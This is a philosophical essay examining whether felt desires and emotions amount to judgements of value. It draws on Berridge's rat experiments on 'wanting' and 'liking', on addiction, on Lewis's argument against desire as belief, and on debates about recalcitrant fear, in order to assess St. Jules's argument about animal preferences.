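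In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. A toxin removed 98–99% of the dopamine from two reward-related areas of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as other rats do. They could also learn to dislike the taste, and then they gaped at it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly without "liking" it more. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, can be apathetic about milkshakes and still give their taste normal ratings.

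Lip-licking doesn't prove that a rat consciously enjoys anything, so these experiments separate two kinds of reaction, but not necessarily two feelings. The Parkinson's patients provide better evidence about feelings because they could say what they enjoyed.

"Wanting" can also change before an animal has had any experience that would justify the change. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, 2013), a metal lever appeared just before a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into a rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a salt shortage, a state the rats had never experienced.

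The next day, the lever appeared without salt water. The rats went to it at once, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. They still ignored another lever that had never predicted anything. Once their salt levels returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes related experiments in which rats short of salt sought out and drank sour or bitter liquids that they had once tasted together with salt, although the liquids no longer contained salt.

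This shows that "wanting" doesn't depend only on memories of how good something was. But it doesn't show that "wanting" can occur without "liking", because over 80% of the rats also showed signs of "liking", such as licking their lips or paws, when they saw the lever.

### Rats that pursue a shock

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, got rats to pursue a metal rod that gave them an electric shock when they touched it. They altered neurons in the central amygdala, a part of the brain involved in responses to both rewards and threats, so that laser light would activate them. The laser came on whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod. In one group of rats the laser could activate every kind of neuron in that area, and in another it could activate only those with a particular type of dopamine receptor.

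Rats in both groups took about 14 shocks a day over the first three days. Control rats took fewer than two, and on the first day they spent about two minutes kicking bedding towards the rod, as rats do with threats. Most of the stimulated rats nibbled, bit or chewed the rod. They climbed over a barrier to reach it, and they worked to hear a sound that had accompanied the shocks. When the researchers turned the laser off on the fourth day, the number of shocks fell by more than three quarters. It rose again when they turned the laser back on.

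The shocks still seem to have hurt while the laser was on, since the rats often flinched when they touched the rod and began avoiding it almost as soon as the laser was off. *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* reports an earlier experiment of the same kind, in which stimulated rats were about as likely as control rats to startle when they first touched the rod.

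The rats don't seem to have put up with the shocks just to get the laser. They could have triggered it by sitting next to the rod without touching it, and none of them did. Some rats wouldn't work for the laser by itself but were still strongly attracted to the rod. And a dummy rod that triggered the laser without giving shocks attracted the stimulated rats no more than it attracted control rats, so the shocks, oddly, seem to have made the rod more attractive.

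These rats may not have wanted something that they felt was bad. Nguyen and Berridge suggest it is more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod than that they "wanted" the shocks. The shock could have felt bad while the rod looked attractive, much as a person can dread a hangover and still be drawn to a bottle.

Edmund Rolls does not accept that "wanting" and "liking" are separate. On his theory, a single specification of a reward, in an animal's genes or from learning, explains both why the animal works for the reward and how it feels on getting it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defends this theory as economical, since evolution has to specify each goal only once, and calls the dissociation between wanting and liking only apparent. But one specification could have two effects, and brain damage or a laser could change one without changing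 the other.

Adam Shriver has argued that physical pain differs from pleasure in this respect. He thinks that in humans and rats, the unpleasantness of pain always occurs together with the desire to get away from it. The rats with the shock rod seem to fit this claim, because they flinched from the shocks even as they kept returning to the rod. They had an aversion to the shocks as well as an attraction to the rod.

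If Shriver is right, bodily pain meets even the strict version of step 2 in the basic argument, which requires both displeasure and an aversive desire. But as St. Jules says, one may still occur without the other in other unpleasant experiences, such as grief, or in other kinds of creature. And even if they always occur together in rats, that might be because the same parts of the brain produce both, so it wouldn't show that either represents anything as bad.

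### The addict

A man who has used cocaine for years may no longer enjoy it much or expect to. He may think it is ruining his life and sincerely want to stop, but still crave it intensely when he sees a friend he used to take it with.

Terry Robinson and Berridge explain such cases by sensitization. In some people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more and more strongly to things associated with the drug, and this stronger reaction can last for months or years after they stop. Their "wanting" grows while their "liking" stays the same or declines. The theory doesn't apply to everyone who takes drugs. Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and they think many drug users could stop if they chose to.

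How far an addict can resist is controversial. *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge 2014) quotes an alcoholic, recorded by William James, who said he couldn't keep from crossing in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. The basic argument depends on whether the cocaine seems good in any way to the cocaine user when he craves it, not on whether he can resist it.

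Even if he thinks that taking the drug would at least end the craving, the craving can't consist in that thought, because he wouldn't need relief if he weren't already craving the drug. In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft that overlaps with Holton and Berridge's chapter, Carruthers similarly says that an addict can have a powerful urge to take a drug while seeing nothing good about taking it except release from the urge. He gives an everyday example from his own habit of playing solitaire as a break from writing. He decides that this game will be the last, doesn't win, and finds himself playing another, although he is bored and would be happy to get back to work.

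"Wanting" can even occur without a felt desire. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too low to feel and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless, and many insisted they were pressing the two equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. By St. Jules's definition, this unconscious "wanting" isn't a felt desire, and it couldn't be a belief-like preference unless the person could become conscious of it.

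### Desire as a belief about reasons

Alex Gregory argues in *Desire as Belief* (2021) that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. If he is right, felt desires are already beliefs about what is worth doing, and the basic argument would need hardly anything more.

On Gregory's view, the cocaine user can want the drug and think he shouldn't take it without contradicting himself, because believing you have some reason to do a thing is compatible with believing you have much better reasons not to. You might have a reason to stay in bed on a cold morning even if you clearly ought to get up. But the cocaine user must still believe he has some reason to take the drug. If he sincerely denies this, Gregory has to say that he is wrong about his own mind or that his craving isn't really a desire.

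Cravings also change in ways that beliefs about reasons don't seem to. Robinson and Berridge mention that flight attendants who smoke usually don't crave cigarettes in the middle of a long flight, but start to near the end. Perhaps they think they have no reason to smoke until they can. This explanation is harder to apply to the cocaine user, who craves cocaine when his friend walks in, though his opinion of it doesn't improve.

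The salt experiment is even harder for this theory to explain. The rats had only ever found the salt water disgusting, and they had never needed salt before. If their attraction to the lever was a belief that they had reason to approach it, they all formed this belief at once and against all their evidence. It seems more natural to say that the lever attracted them whatever they believed about it.

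The opposite problem is that people can believe they have a reason to do something without feeling any desire to do it, like the person who never flosses. Gregory's view isn't specifically about felt desires, so he can say that she wants to floss but feels no urge to. This may be right about the ordinary word "want", but it makes the view less useful to St. Jules, because if the belief can exist without the feeling, we still need to know how the two are related.

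### Lewis's argument

David Lewis argued in 1988 that wanting something can't be the same as believing that it is good, even for a perfectly rational person. His argument is about the strength of desires. Your credence in a claim is how confident you are that it is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. If wanting *A* just is believing that *A* is good, then the strength of your desire for *A* should presumably equal your credence in *G*, the claim that *A* is good. In symbols, *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G*). For simplicity, suppose that *A* has a value of 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't.

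Suppose Anna has applied for a job. *A* is the claim that she gets it, and *G* is the claim that getting it would be good. Her credence in *A* is 0.5 and her credence in *G* is 0.4, and she thinks neither bears on the other. According to the equation, her desire for the job should have a strength of 0.4.

Standard decision theory gives the same result so far. It calculates how desirable an event is by averaging the values of the possibilities in which the event happens, weighting each by its probability given the event. If Anna supposes that she gets the job, her credence that this is good is still 0.4, so *V*(*A*) is 0.4.

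Then a friend who knows the result teases her: "Either you've got the job, or you've missed out on a good one." The friend has told her that *A* or *G* is true, which she previously thought had a probability of 0.7. This rules out only the possibility that she hasn't got the job and it wouldn't have been good. Anna divides her credence in each remaining possibility by 0.7, so that they again add up to 1:

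| Does she get the job? | Is getting it good? | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.2 | about 0.29 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | about 0.43 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | about 0.29 |
| No | No | 0.3 | 0 |

Her credence that the job is good has risen from 0.4 to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. According to the equation, she should now want it more. But the friend's remark hasn't changed the relative likelihoods of the possibilities in which she gets the job, so her credence that it is good, given that she gets it, is still 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Standard decision theory implies that she should want it exactly as much as before.

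The problem is general. *V*(*A*) depends only on the possibilities in which *A* is true, so learning that *A* is true can't change it. If the equation holds both before and after you learn *A*, your credence in *G* can't change either, so *G* must be independent of *A*. And if the equation is true of every rational person, *G* must be independent of *A* whatever her credences are. Anna's case shows that this requirement is too strong, because an ordinary piece of evidence destroyed the independence. Letting goodness come in degrees doesn't help. The equation would then require the average goodness that Anna expects from the job to be the same whether or not she supposes that she has got it, and new evidence could again make the two differ.

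Huw Price replied in 1989 that the equation should use a conditional credence, so that how strongly you want something equals your credence that it is good given that it happens, or *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G* | *A*). In Anna's case this stays at 0.4 after the remark, as decision theory requires. It also seems sensible to work out whether you want a job by imagining that you have it and asking whether that would be good. But Lewis had already shown in the 1970s that a conditional credence can't in general be the same as a credence in any single claim. So on Price's version, wanting the job isn't having a certain degree of belief in one claim about it.

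In 1997, Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek examined whether Lewis's argument works under other versions of decision theory. The calculation above uses evidential decision theory. In causal decision theory, which Lewis favoured, we work out how good things would be if Anna got the job by using her present credences about whatever her getting it wouldn't affect. If getting the job doesn't affect whether it is a good one, the relevant credence after the remark is 0.57, so her desire should rise to 0.57, as the original equation implies. Learning that *A* is true can change *V*(*A*) on this theory, so Lewis's argument doesn't work in its original form.

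Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only an equation between strength of desire and degree of belief. Someone could hold that desires are beliefs about value without accepting that equation. Two people might be equally sure that it would be good to visit their mother, and equally sure how good, while one of them feels a much stronger desire to go. Gregory's claim is about reasons, and Lewis's result applies to it only if we add a similar equation. The result also doesn't apply to the idea that desires are appearances of value, because an appearance isn't a degree of confidence. And it is irrelevant to whether a rat's aversion to a hot plate is a judgement, which doesn't depend on the rat having precise credences.

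### Desire as an appearance of value

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1987 that desire is more like perception than belief, and that to want something is for it to seem as if it would be good. Graham Oddie defended a similar view in *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), where he treats desires as experiences of value. This helps explain how a cocaine user can want the drug without believing that it is good, since it can still seem good to them.

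Oddie also points out that how things appear depends on where we are. A distant mountain looks small, although we don't think it is. Similarly, a stranger's suffering may move us less than our own child's, although we don't think it is less bad. A cigarette could also seem better to the flight attendants when they are about to land, even if their opinion of smoking hasn't changed.

Michael Milona and Mark Schroeder (2019) think that desires are appearances of reasons, not of goodness. One advantage of this view is that it connects desire more closely with action. It might seem good to you that a stranger on the other side of the world is having a nice lunch, but you probably have no urge to do anything about it. A reason is always a reason for someone to do something, so if you seem to have a reason to eat the cake in front of you, it makes sense that you feel drawn to eat it. But if a rat's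 desires are also appearances of reasons, their content would have to be very simple, something like "to be avoided", which would be hard to distinguish from a command.

The main objection to appearance theories is that they may explain less than they seem to. If cocaine seems good to a user only in the sense that he is drawn to it, then "seeming good" is just another name for the craving. If seeming good involves something more, he may be able to tell us that he doesn't experience it. Defenders can reply that the craving is an appearance he has learned to disregard, but he might insist that he isn't disregarding anything and is simply drawn to the drug. Quinn's example of a man who is disposed to turn on radios without seeing any point in it shows that such a desire makes sense, at least in theory.

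Avery Archer, one of the critics St. Jules cites, argues against the view, held by some philosophers, that desires give us reasons to intend to do things by presenting them as good, just as perceptions give us reasons to believe things by presenting them as true. The two cases do seem different. If you see that it is raining, you have a reason to believe just that. If a second drink seems good to you, the corresponding belief is that a second drink would be good. Intending to drink it is a further step, which the comparison with perception doesn't explain.

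This criticism does less damage to the basic argument than to the theories it targets. St. Jules needs the rat's aversion only to present the plate as bad, and it could do that even if it gave the rat no good reason to avoid the plate.

Carruthers's version of the appearance theory may avoid the charge of emptiness. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that to desire something is to represent it with pleasure built into the representation. When you imagine a swim, your brain responds with some pleasure, which becomes part of how you imagine the swim. Because he thinks pleasure represents adaptive value, your desire can be correct or incorrect, as a belief can. The urge to act is a separate part of the desire, and only the urge has the direction of fit that philosophers usually ascribe to desires. So on this view, "seeming good" is more than being drawn to something, and one could occur without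 the other.

A drawback is that this sense of "desire" excludes incentive salience without pleasure. In *Liking versus Wanting*, Carruthers argues that "wanting" is really a goal, like an intention, which the brain's reward system can create without presenting the goal as good. The cocaine user then feels bad because something is frustrating this goal. But Carruthers distinguishes "wanting" from ordinary longing, in which the thing longed for does seem good. If he is right, experiments on "wanting" are weaker evidence about felt desires than St. Jules's definition of such desires suggests. A thirsty person's longing for water could present the water as good even if the cocaine user's craving presents nothing as good.

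### Desire as directed attention

T. M. Scanlon described a third kind of theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He says that, in one important sense of "desire", you want something if your attention keeps turning to considerations that seem to count in favour of it. Someone who wants a new computer may keep noticing how slow his old one is, even if he thinks the old one is good enough. St. Jules finds theories like this attractive because felt desires seem to depend at least partly on attention.

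They fit much of the evidence. Robinson and Berridge report that drug cues capture the attention of people with addictions, sometimes involuntarily. They also report a study in which heroin users whose attention was more strongly drawn to heroin cues were more likely to relapse within three months. Some drug users "chase ghosts", looking for pebbles that resemble lumps of the drug.

One objection to Scanlon's theory is that we can want things without attending to them. You may want to get home while driving there, even if your attention is on a podcast the whole way. This isn't a serious problem for a theory of felt desires, since you probably aren't feeling the desire at the time. A bigger problem is that Scanlon's theory also requires the considerations to seem to count in favour of something. This makes it partly a theory of desire as an appearance of reasons, so it faces the same question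 of whether the cocaine user, let alone the rat, has any such appearance.

Attention without the appearance of reasons isn't enough to make an object seem good or bad. The salt lever had presumably caught the rats' attention both when it repelled them and when it attracted them. A car alarm or a song stuck in your head can hold your attention without your having any opinion of it. So we can know that the rat can't ignore the plate without knowing whether the plate seems bad to it, good to it, or neither.

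### Which of these does the basic argument need?

Gregory's theory would give St. Jules the strongest conclusion, because every felt desire would be a belief about what to do. But his argument doesn't require anything so strong, and the salt experiment suggests that desires can change in ways that beliefs about reasons would not. Attention alone is too weak to support his argument, so he needs some version of the appearance theory, on which a felt desire presents its object as good or bad. He can then ask whether presenting an object as good or bad is enough to count as judging it so.

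An aversion that only captures attention doesn't represent anything as bad. If a rat's aversion to a plate also makes the rat ready to back away, we can predict which way it will move, but we can't conclude that the plate seems bad to it, because a command or a mere disposition could produce the same readiness. To represent the plate as bad, the aversion has to carry information about whether the plate is harmful, and the rat has to use the aversion because it carries that information.

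Some "wanting" might meet this condition. When the salt lever became attractive, the rats' bodies were signalling a shortage of salt, so the attraction was a good guide to what they seemed to need. By the standard Carruthers applies to pleasure, we could say that the attraction represented the lever as good, and that the laser made rats misrepresent the shock rod they were drawn to. But the attraction was also a good guide to what the rats would do next, so an imperativist can describe it as a command to approach. The experiments on "wanting" don't settle this disagreement, which is the same as the one about pain.

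Felt desires therefore give the basic argument little support of their own. If unpleasantness represents badness, the rat's aversion to the plate can represent the plate as bad by including some unpleasantness, as when the sight of the plate feels frightening. But if the cocaine user's craving includes no pleasure in the thought of the drug, and nothing else that presents the drug as good, he has a strong felt desire for cocaine but no belief-like preference for it.

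## Is a feeling a judgement, or only an appearance that a judgement can overrule?

Even if a feeling presents something as bad, it may not be a belief that the thing is bad, because people don't believe everything that appears to them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal after you measure them and find that they are equal. You then believe that they are equal, and this belief conflicts with how they look, not with a second belief.

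Feelings can conflict with beliefs too. Joan is a nurse who sincerely thinks her work is good, but she dreads it every Sunday evening. If her dread is a belief that her work isn't good, then she holds contradictory beliefs every Sunday. It seems more natural to say that her work appears bad to her on Sundays, although she doesn't believe it is.

St. Jules raises this objection himself and lists several possible replies without choosing between them. Philosophers of emotion have argued about a similar problem for decades, because some think every emotion is a judgement of value.

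### Are emotions judgements?

The ancient Stoics thought that a judgement takes two steps. First something appears to you to be so, and then you assent to the appearance. They also thought that emotions are judgements, so being afraid would mean assenting to the appearance that something bad is about to happen. Martha Nussbaum defends a modern version of this theory in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, but she disagrees with the Stoics that these judgements are all false.

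If animals and babies can't make judgements, the theory seems to imply that they have no emotions. According to Metapsychology's review of her book *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum avoids this by rejecting the Stoics' low opinion of what animals and children can do. She uses a broad sense of "cognitive" that doesn't require language. Her chapter *Humans and Other Animals* (2012) opens with a fight between men and elephants that the Roman leader Pompey staged in 55 BCE. Pliny wrote that when the elephants lost hope of escape, they seemed to beg the crowd for pity, and the crowd turned on Pompey. The story suggests that people readily see despair in elephants, but it doesn't show whether the despair was a judgement. St. Jules makes a claim like Nussbaum's for animals much simpler than elephants, and extends it from emotions to pain.

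The main objection to Nussbaum's theory comes from emotions that persist despite a contrary belief. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003) call such emotions "recalcitrant" in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*. The usual example is someone who is afraid of flying although she believes it is safe. If her fear is a judgement, she judges both that she is in danger and that she isn't. Robert Solomon, who thought of emotions as "hasty and dogmatic" judgements, accepted that they can conflict with a person's considered view. But many philosophers think this view makes the fearful flyer too irrational, since someone who asserted both that the plane was dangerous and that it wasn't would be much more confused than she is.

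This objection led many philosophers to perceptual theories, on which fear is more like seeing that something is dangerous than judging that it is. The flyer's fear would then be like the Müller-Lyer lines looking unequal. But Grzankowski (2020), in *Navigating recalcitrant emotions*, describes a problem for these theories too. Nobody thinks you should try to stop the lines from looking unequal, but the flyer may well feel that she ought to get over her fear, even though perceptual theories seem to imply that nothing is wrong with her.

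Michael Brady thinks that when someone fears flying but believes it is safe, her fear does more than an illusion does. According to *Preparing for the worst* (Armitage 2025), Brady holds that fear makes her look out for threats, which inclines her to believe that she is in danger, and that it also gets her ready to act. On his view, she is therefore wasting attention and energy, as if she were preparing for a race that she sees no need to run. Armitage doubts that an inclination is enough to make someone irrational. If you are watching a campfire and briefly feel like putting your hand in the flames, you aren't irrational unless you do it. The flyer might even deserve credit for boarding the plane in spite of her fear.

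Sabine Döring thinks the fear itself is not irrational. The flyer becomes irrational only if she lets it guide her actions or reasoning, for example by taking a slower and more expensive train when she thinks she ought to fly. In Döring's view, the flyer regards her judgement as true, while the content of her fear only appears true to her.

Neither position helps St. Jules much. On Döring's view, the flyer's fear is an appearance. On Brady's view, it is an appearance that also inclines her towards a belief, but she can resist that inclination, and if she does, she doesn't have the belief.

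### Could she believe both?

St. Jules's replies include three ways the feeling and the thought might both be beliefs. One is that they are about different things. Joan's work could be bad for her this evening and good for her in the long run, or she might hate the paperwork but not the job. Hagit Benbaji has a related view of persistent emotions. *CFP*, a call for papers on the subject from the philosophy journal Synthese, summarises it as the view that such an emotion rests on a partial reason, which an all-things-considered judgement outweighs.

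This works well for Joan, and for the patient in the dentist's chair, whose pain can be bad although the treatment is good. It is less convincing for the flyer, who fears that this flight is dangerous while believing that it isn't. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that some people with a fear of flying are really afraid of having a panic attack on board, which is a reasonable fear. A flyer might also think a crash so terrible that even a tiny chance of one is worth avoiding. But other flyers are simply afraid that the plane will crash, even though they think the chance is too small to worry about.

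Bodily pain can conflict with belief just as directly. If evaluativists are right, an unpleasant pain felt in a missing foot represents the foot as in a bad state, but the person knows that she has no foot. We can't resolve the conflict by saying that the pain is correct about another aspect of the foot, or about its state at a later time.

St. Jules also suggests that the two beliefs might come from separate systems in the mind. The conflict would then be like a disagreement between two people, neither of whom contradicts herself. This may explain how the flyer's fear survives everything she knows about planes. But the systems that produce visual experience are also partly separate from the ones we reason with, so the same argument would imply that you believe the Müller-Lyer lines are unequal. Most people would conclude that the argument proves too much. Also, if the fear belongs only to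 a part of the flyer, then she herself doesn't believe that the plane is dangerous, whereas a belief-like preference is meant to belong to the individual.

Or perhaps people do hold contradictory beliefs. Someone may answer yes to a question and no when it is reworded. Pendoley (2023), in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs*, argues that philosophers have compared emotions with an idealised notion of belief. Real beliefs can be very stubborn. Psychologists have found that people go on drawing inferences from misinformation after someone has corrected it. If a belief can survive evidence against it, the flyer's fear might be a belief even though it survives the evidence she has against it.

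Pendoley's evidence weakens the claim that no belief could behave as the fear does, but the flyer still differs from most people with inconsistent beliefs. If you point out to someone that she has given opposite answers to the same question, she will usually withdraw one or explain why they don't conflict. The flyer is already aware of her conflict when she says "I know it's silly", and she has no second opinion to withdraw.

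Nussbaum can avoid saying that the flyer believes both things at once. *What if Kant Had Had a Cognitive Theory of the Emotions?* describes her view that a person in emotional conflict moves back and forth between beliefs. This seems true of some conflicts. A man whose wife has just died may keep half-expecting her to come home and then remembering that she won't. But the flyer can recite accident statistics while gripping her armrests, and it would be odd if she changed her mind about whether the plane is safe several times in one sentence.

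Grzankowski had earlier argued, in *The real trouble with recalcitrant emotions* (2017), that judgement theories can deal with conflict better than their critics allow, but only if people are unaware of a great many of their own judgements. He thought this was the serious problem for these theories. The flyer would have to be wrong when she says that she doesn't believe she is in danger. People are sometimes wrong about what they believe, but it is hard to accept that they are wrong whenever they have a feeling they disagree with. This is a particular problem for St. Jules, because he requires belief-like preferences to be conscious or capable of becoming so. He can say that the flyer is conscious of the fear, but he would still have to explain why she doesn't recognise the supposed judgement as hers when she is fully conscious of it.

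### Why should the thought be the belief and not the feeling?

Suppose Joan's dread and her good opinion of her work can't both be beliefs. St. Jules asks why the opinion, rather than the dread, should count as the belief. We might instead say that she believes her work is bad and merely has the thought that it is good.

Some philosophers favour a less sharp distinction between feeling and judgement. McCormick proposes in *The divide between belief and emotion is an illusion* that beliefs are emotions, because believing something involves feeling that it is the case. A considered judgement also isn't always better than a feeling. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery because of how he feels, although he judges that he ought to turn Jim in. Most readers think his feelings were right.

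A mistaken belief is still a belief. Huck's view that he ought to turn Jim in counts as a belief because he reaches it when he thinks the matter over, says it to himself, and feels guilty for not acting on it. To decide whether a feeling is also a belief, we can ask whether it responds to evidence as beliefs do, and whether the person reasons with it as she does with her beliefs.

Emotions often respond to evidence. Carruthers points out that jumping out of a plane can be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether you think your parachute works. If you smell smoke and are afraid, the fear usually goes away when you see that a neighbour is having a barbecue. By contrast, the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal however often you measure them. Pendoley concludes that emotions are in this respect more like beliefs than like sensations, and that stubborn fears are exceptions.

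Pain responds much less to evidence than ordinary fear does. A doctor who tells you that your stubbed toe isn't broken may stop you worrying about it, but your toe will still hurt. So by the evidence test, ordinary fear may be closer to belief and bodily pain closer to an illusion. This is awkward for the basic argument, both because it treats all feelings alike and because pain is the feeling we can attribute to the widest range of animals.

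The flyer's fear looks less like a judgement when we consider how she reasons. Armitage imagines that it leads her to work out what she would do in a crash. He argues that she only *accepts* that the plane is in danger, meaning that she treats it as true when deciding what to do, even though she seems to be reasoning from a belief. People often accept things they don't believe. A lawyer may plan a defence as if her client were innocent while doubting that he is. The lawyer has a good reason to do this and the flyer has none, so Armitage thinks the flyer is being impractical rather than contradicting herself.

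The fear also influences only a few of the things the flyer does, whereas a belief is available for any purpose to which it is relevant. D'Arms and Jacobson say that we have to consider a phobic person's behaviour as a whole, which isn't much like an ordinary frightened person's. The flyer may sweat and grip her seat. But if she believed that the plane was likely to crash, she would presumably also warn the other passengers, and she wouldn't have booked a hotel for that night or put her children in the next row.

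The same question applies to the rat with the burnt paw. If the rat limps and licks the paw but makes no other use of the fact that something is wrong, its pain resembles the flyer's fear. If it also chooses new routes, approaches similar plates carefully and gives up food it would have to cross the plate to reach, something in the rat has a wider influence on its behaviour, though this may be an expectation learned from the pain rather than the pain itself.

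Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, in *Do Emotions Represent Values?*, note that everyone can agree that an animal's fear of a predator resembles a judgement of danger to some degree, in its causes and its effects on behaviour. They think very little follows from this. For an interpretationist, the resemblance might justify talk of judgements, but it wouldn't show that the fear is a separate state with its own content, on which a judgement of danger could be based.

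### Does wine taste better if you expect it to?

Beliefs can change feelings even when the stimulus stays the same. Carruthers cites experiments in which people who expected a wine to taste good found it tasted better, and people who expected to smell body odour found the smell worse. Similarly, people who expect a treatment to relieve their pain feel less of it (the placebo effect), and people who expect something to hurt feel more pain (the nocebo effect).

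Carruthers uses these findings to show that the processes behind valence aren't entirely "bottom-up". Your brain may react to a smell automatically within moments, but what you think the smell is can then make it more or less unpleasant. So we can't argue that feelings must be appearances on the grounds that our beliefs don't affect them. Even pain, which did badly on the evidence test, doesn't depend only on what is happening in the body.

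This doesn't establish St. Jules's view, because something can be influenced by beliefs without being a belief. For example, believing you have a fever can make you feel hot, but feeling hot isn't a belief. It is also controversial how far beliefs influence what we see and hear. If they often do, this kind of influence can't distinguish beliefs from perceptions.

A better test is whether the feeling changes as a belief should. Suppose a host tells you that a cheap wine is expensive, and it tastes delicious. Price is some evidence of quality, so your judgement of the wine should become more favourable, and your pleasure increases too. Then the host admits that he lied. If your pleasure depended on the price as a judgement does, it should fall back to what it would have been without the lie. If the wine still tastes just as good, the lie has affected your pleasure without your treating the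 price as a reason. We could run the same test with a sugar pill by telling someone what it contains after it has relieved their pain, and seeing whether the pain returns.

Even if your pleasure follows your opinion of the wine, that might not show that the pleasure is a judgement. The opinion could direct your attention to the wine's better qualities, and the pleasure could be a response to those. Visual appearances sometimes change in this way. Once someone tells you that a picture of black and white blotches contains a dog, you may suddenly see it, so the picture's appearance changes along with your belief.

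The placebo effect raises a further difficulty for the idea that pain is a judgement about the body. A person who has taken a sugar pill for a burn may think that the burn is as bad as before and that the pill has only dulled the pain. If her pain were a judgement about how bad the burn is, that judgement would have become milder without any evidence that the burn is less serious. She expected to feel less pain, and she felt less because she expected to. Ordinary judgements about an injury don't change in this way, since expecting to think that a burn is mild gives you no reason to think so.

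### Entertaining and affirming

The proposal that judging means entertaining a thought and affirming it is close to the Stoic account of assent. If the proposal is right, the basic argument requires that an animal in pain affirms something and doesn't only entertain it.

Fear at the cinema seems to count against the view that a feeling is a judgement. A woman watching a horror film may be rigid with fear although she doesn't believe that the monster exists, or that she will ever meet anything like it. She entertains the thought of the monster without affirming it.

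A defender of the basic argument can reply that she does affirm something, namely that such a monster would be terrible. Carruthers's account of decisions makes this reply more plausible. When you read a menu, you might imagine eating the oysters. If the idea disgusts you, the disgust is real and makes you order something else. So the disgust seems to be part of your actual opinion of oysters, although you only imagined the meal.

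Whether this is affirming depends on what affirming involves, and St. Jules offers several possibilities. It might be acting as if the thought were true, in which case your disgust at the oysters qualifies. It might instead require the thought to be more consistent with your other beliefs than merely entertained thoughts are. Then the flyer's fear doesn't qualify, because she lets it keep conflicting with what she knows. Or affirming might involve a concept of truth, or at least an ability to tell what is real from what one has imagined. The first possibility suits the basic argument best, but it also implies that the flyer affirms that the plane is dangerous whenever she grips her seat.

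Some philosophers follow Spinoza in holding that we automatically believe whatever we represent and can only reject it afterwards. If they are right, the flyer automatically believes that her plane is dangerous, and her knowledge of statistics doesn't remove the belief. This would allow feelings to be judgements, but judging would then require no more than representing something, so the woman in the cinema would also believe in the monster.

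### Does an animal believe whatever it feels?

St. Jules suggests that a creature that can't entertain possibilities may have no need to distinguish them from beliefs, and may believe everything it perceives. If so, the conflict objection might apply only to creatures like us. The look of the Müller-Lyer lines counts as a mere appearance because you can measure the lines and overrule that appearance. If a rat can't question its pain, but acts on it and learns from it without reservation, then the pain does everything for the rat that a belief could do.

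The Stoics would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If judging takes assent, a creature that can't give or withhold assent never judges anything, even if nothing stops its feelings from guiding it. We could say that the rat believes what it feels, if believing something only means being guided by it, or that the rat has no beliefs of this kind, if believing something means accepting it.

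It is also doubtful that rats can't entertain anything. Before a rat runs, cells in its brain sometimes fire in a sequence that matches the route, which may mean it is representing a path it hasn't yet taken. The rat might not be conscious of this. Carruthers cites evidence that some birds can plan several steps ahead, even when they can't see everything they will need. So St. Jules's suggestion may apply mostly to simpler animals, and we are less sure that those animals have conscious feelings.

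Overruling an appearance does not always require reflection, either. Suppose a shadow passes over a rat's cage every day and nothing bad ever follows. At first the rat freezes. After a few weeks, it might still tense up but go on eating. One explanation is that the shadow still seems dangerous to the rat, but the rat has learned to expect no harm and acts on that expectation. Its fear would then be like the flyer's, even though the rat has never thought about whether its fears are accurate. If the rat instead stopped tensing up, that would suggest that the fear itself responds to evidence.

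The first result would be ambiguous, because the rat might keep eating only because it is hungry. An experimenter could check by varying how much the rat has eaten beforehand. If a well-fed rat also ignores the shadow, hunger is a less likely explanation. Experiments like this could show whether an animal's feelings determine what it does or are only one source of information among several. If they are only one source, it would be hard to maintain that every feeling the animal has is a belief, though the experiments wouldn't settle what belief is.

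### Beliefs based on feelings

St. Jules also points out that even if feelings are only appearances, animals could have beliefs about them or beliefs that take them into account. The rat's pain would make the burn seem bad, and the rat might then come to believe that it is bad. This is the causal reading of the basic argument, and it avoids the conflict objection completely, but we would need evidence that the animal forms such a belief.

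Feelings and behaviour may not be enough for a judgement of value. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, describes Rafael, who thinks that professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he gets caught up in the excitement, watches matches in pubs and learns about the players. When Spain scores against Germany in the final, he is frustrated and thinks his frustration is fitting. When asked later whether football is a worthy pursuit, he still says no. Kubala concludes that Rafael values football without believing that it is valuable.

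According to Kubala, the only grounds for saying that Rafael has the belief without realising it would be his new feelings and habits. If these can exist without the belief, they don't show that he has it. The rat's case is similar, except that the rat can't tell us that it disagrees with its feelings.

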